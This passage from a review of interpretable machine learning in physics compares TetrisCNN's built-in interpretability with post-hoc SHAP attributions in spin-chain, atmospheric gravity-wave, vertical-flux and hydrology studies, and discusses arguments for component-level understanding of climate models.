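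Each branch has an exact physical meaning because a spin's square is always 1. Any function of two neighbouring spins can therefore be written as

α + βS₁ + γS₂ + δS₁S₂.

Averaged over the system, this depends only on the average spin and the average product of neighbouring spins. Such products are called spin correlators.

The researchers tested TetrisCNN on three simulated datasets. Two contained measurements of the same chain of 150 quantum spins in different directions, z and y. The third came from a two-dimensional model in which the energy depends on the product of the four spins around each square. Only one branch stayed active in each case:

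| Data | Spins in the active branch | What it measures | Known physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, z direction | 1 | Average spin | This is the order parameter |
| Chain, y direction | 2 neighbours | Average product of neighbours | The average spin has no information here, but this product changes quickly at the transition |
| Two-dimensional model | 2 × 2 square | Average product of the four spins | The energy depends on this product |

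This is strong evidence that the network found the right quantities, since the reference comes from theory and not from the model. In the y direction, the active branch was almost exactly 0.122C + 0.0015, where C is the average product of neighbours. The formula for the network's final prediction of the field strength g is harder to interpret:

g = 108[(C + 0.16)² − 0.067]² + 0.226.

A physicist would recognise C but not the constants. The transition also appears in a slightly different place in the branch than in the final prediction, and Cybiński and colleagues leave open which is the better guide.

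The TetrisCNN paper includes no comparison with SHAP run on an ordinary network. SHAP would probably have been less useful, even if it were perfectly accurate. If the background spins are independent and average zero, SHAP splits each product of neighbours evenly between the two spins. All the spins away from the ends of the chain would then have about the same global importance, which would not show a physicist that the products matter. SHAP interaction values could show the pairs, but they would take a lot of computation for 150 spins. TetrisCNN's advantage comes from describing the system in terms of correlators, which its designers chose because physicists already use them.

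Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, apply the network to experimental data from an 8 × 8 and a 6 × 7 array of atoms, which include measurement errors, edge effects and other imperfections. The network detected the transitions and expressed its decision boundaries as formulas in measurable correlators. Its training labels came from other methods' estimates of where each transition lies, so a wrong estimate would have led to a formula for the wrong boundary.

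The same researchers warn that experimental noise can affect explanations even more than predictions, and that it increases the number of models that fit equally well. In a conference talk, *Beyond Explainability*, Cybinski and Dawid likewise claim that interpretable architectures have advantages over post-hoc methods in physics, but their abstract gives no measurements.

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying that a model has learned an expected concept and discovering a new one. The simulated tests of TetrisCNN are a successful verification, but they do not show how it would perform on a phase whose order parameter lies outside its set of shapes, which went up to 5 × 5 spins in the 2024 version.

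### Gravity waves and SHAP

Opaque networks can also give attributions that make physical sense. *Interpretable Neural Networks to Predict Momentum Fluxes of Orographic Gravity Waves* calls its networks interpretable, but the interpretation comes from SHAP. The networks are U-Nets, which compress and then re-expand their input, with 2.6 million parameters each. They use wind and temperature at 37 atmospheric levels and five descriptions of the terrain to predict how much momentum the waves carry at each level. They explained between 56% and 72% of the variance on data from a different year.

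The SHAP scores showed that terrain and east–west wind were the most important input groups. To predict the east–west momentum flux at a given level, the networks relied mostly on the wind at that level and just below it. This fits theory, because the waves travel mainly upwards and the wind at each level determines whether they can continue.

The researchers described how these patterns compared with theory but did not score the agreement. Some of the patterns would have been hard to count as failures. For example, the networks also used winds above the level they were predicting, which the researchers suggest could reflect changes in wind with height, new waves that form when others break, or correlations with no causal role. The division of credit among the terrain inputs is also uncertain, because the two most important, the slope and the variation in height, have a correlation of 0.98.

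The study also included a more transparent model, a physics-based scheme by Lott and Miller that many climate models use, but the researchers compared only its predictions with the U-Net's. For the drag that the waves exert on the atmosphere, the U-Net had an R² of 0.76 and the scheme had −0.36. The comparison favours the U-Net because it was trained on this kind of data, whereas the scheme covers only waves from mountains and includes smaller waves that are missing from the data. The researchers had rewritten the scheme in Python, so they could also have calculated its SHAP values. These would have been a numerical reference for what the theory predicts, though not for what the real atmosphere does.

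### Two importance rankings for vertical fluxes

In *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) used two methods to measure the importance of a neural network's inputs, and the results disagreed. They trained the network, which has eight hidden layers, on a detailed simulation of the atmosphere over the Gulf Stream. It uses 244 inputs to predict how much heat, moisture and momentum move up or down through processes too small for an ordinary climate model to represent.

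One method was ablation, which meant adding or removing groups of inputs and retraining the network. Adding vertical wind speed after all the other inputs improved performance by about 20%. The inputs that measure horizontal divergence (air spreading out or coming together) also helped considerably. But SHAP gave vertical wind speed a fairly low score and the divergence inputs an extremely low one.

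Both results can be correct. SHAP describes how one trained network uses its inputs, while ablation measures how well a new network performs without some of them. Vertical wind speed mattered most during organised heavy rain, which made up only about 0.3% of the samples and so had little influence on the average SHAP score. Ismaili and colleagues suggest that the network made little use of the divergence inputs because other inputs carried similar information. A physicist ranking the inputs would have to decide which of these two measures to use.

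The importance of vertical wind speed was also partly an artefact of the data. The researchers had averaged the wind from the detailed simulation onto a coarser grid. The ablation results made them suspicious, so they compared the averaged wind with the wind in a comparable low-resolution simulation and found that the strongest upward winds were more than twice as strong in the averaged data. The averaged wind therefore probably contained information about small-scale motion that an ordinary climate model would not have. Even a SHAP score that perfectly described how the network used this input could mislead someone who wanted to use the network in a climate model.

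Many of the signs made physical sense. For instance, cold northerly wind near the sea surface went with upward movement of heat and moisture. Contrary to what the researchers expected, upward moisture flux went with more stable air, where warm air lies above cold. They suggest that stability suppresses ordinary vertical convection and allows slanted convection instead. This may be right, but the opposite sign would also have seemed to make physical sense, so neither result could have been evidence against the network.

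Ismaili and colleagues also trained a linear regression as a transparent comparison. It predicted much less accurately than the network, especially for momentum, and they did not compare its coefficients with the SHAP values or with theory. Their results also suggest that a familiar physical quantity is not always the best input. In a smaller version of the network, replacing the two components of divergence with their sum reduced performance by an average of 25%.

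### Other uses of SHAP in hydrology

According to *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026), hydrologists rely mainly on post-hoc attributions. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) applied SHAP to two types of black-box network and, based on 200 samples, found that pumping and recharge were the main influences on groundwater. Rainfall and temperature mattered less, which the researchers consider reasonable in a dry climate. The agreement between the two networks is mildly reassuring, but both could have learned the same misleading correlation.

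*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (2025) comes closer to an independent check. It studies hydrologic connectivity, or how wet areas of a landscape link up and send water to a stream, using data from a physics-based simulation that had no explicit rule for connectivity. Average SHAP values identified the timing of the sudden rise in streamflow, while average soil moisture changed only gradually. This shows that SHAP can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in the inputs, but not whether a transparent model would have revealed it equally well.

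These studies show that post-hoc attributions can look physically plausible, but they do not compare those attributions with a transparent model's. To make that comparison, researchers would need to score both against the same reference, such as the derivatives that Higgs and colleagues calculated from the Lorenz equations.

### The argument for understanding components

O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that climate scientists should move beyond post-hoc methods. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

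- **Instrumental:** knowing how well a model performs on a test.
- **Statistical:** knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs, which is what SHAP and similar methods can provide.
- **Component-level:** knowing which part of the model causes a particular success or failure.

Their standard is the way scientists have improved physics-based climate models. In the 1990s, for example, several models implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction in the Southern Hemisphere. Researchers suspected that the models' treatment of clouds was the cause. When they replaced the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observed ones, the implied direction of heat transport became correct.

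The paper gives a similar example from machine learning. A weather network based on Fourier transforms became unstable in forecasts of more than about ten days. Its developers traced the problem to the transforms, which treat the Earth's surface as a flat, repeating grid and so fail near the poles. They replaced the transforms with functions designed for a sphere, and the new network stayed stable for up to a year. SHAP would have helped little, because the problem was in how the network processed its inputs, not in which inputs it used.

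Scientists can test post-hoc methods against benchmarks, such as whether changing a supposedly important input changes the prediction. O'Loughlin and colleagues welcome these tests but argue that they provide only more statistical understanding, since they examine the explainer's inputs and outputs.

This is a good argument for building models from parts that scientists can test, but it is not evidence that such models have more physically consistent attributions. The weather network was still a black box after its developers fixed it, and so was Beucler's network with conservation layers. The network trained with a penalty also did well in the warmer climate, without any special component. O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a model's components is not always better, because important behaviour often arises from interactions between them.

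Post-hoc methods are better suited to detecting when a model relies on the wrong inputs. For example, saliency maps exposed the markers that networks used to detect COVID-19 in radiographs, without anyone understanding the networks' layers. *Revealing the drivers of turbulence anisotropy over flat and complex terrain* (2025) defends these methods against the complaint that machine learning contains no physics. It argues that the methods can help scientists discover physical relationships in data with many variables, and proposes comparing the relationships a model has learned with those in the data. This comparison can reveal a badly fitted model, but as Oh and Jin argue, it cannot distinguish between different structures that would produce the same data.

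The flood-prediction study takes a position between the two sides. It criticises raw SHAP values because they do not distinguish between mechanisms, such as snowmelt floods and flash floods. It therefore combines the values into concepts that hydrologists recognise, which gives a post-hoc explanation some of the physical vocabulary that TetrisCNN has by design.
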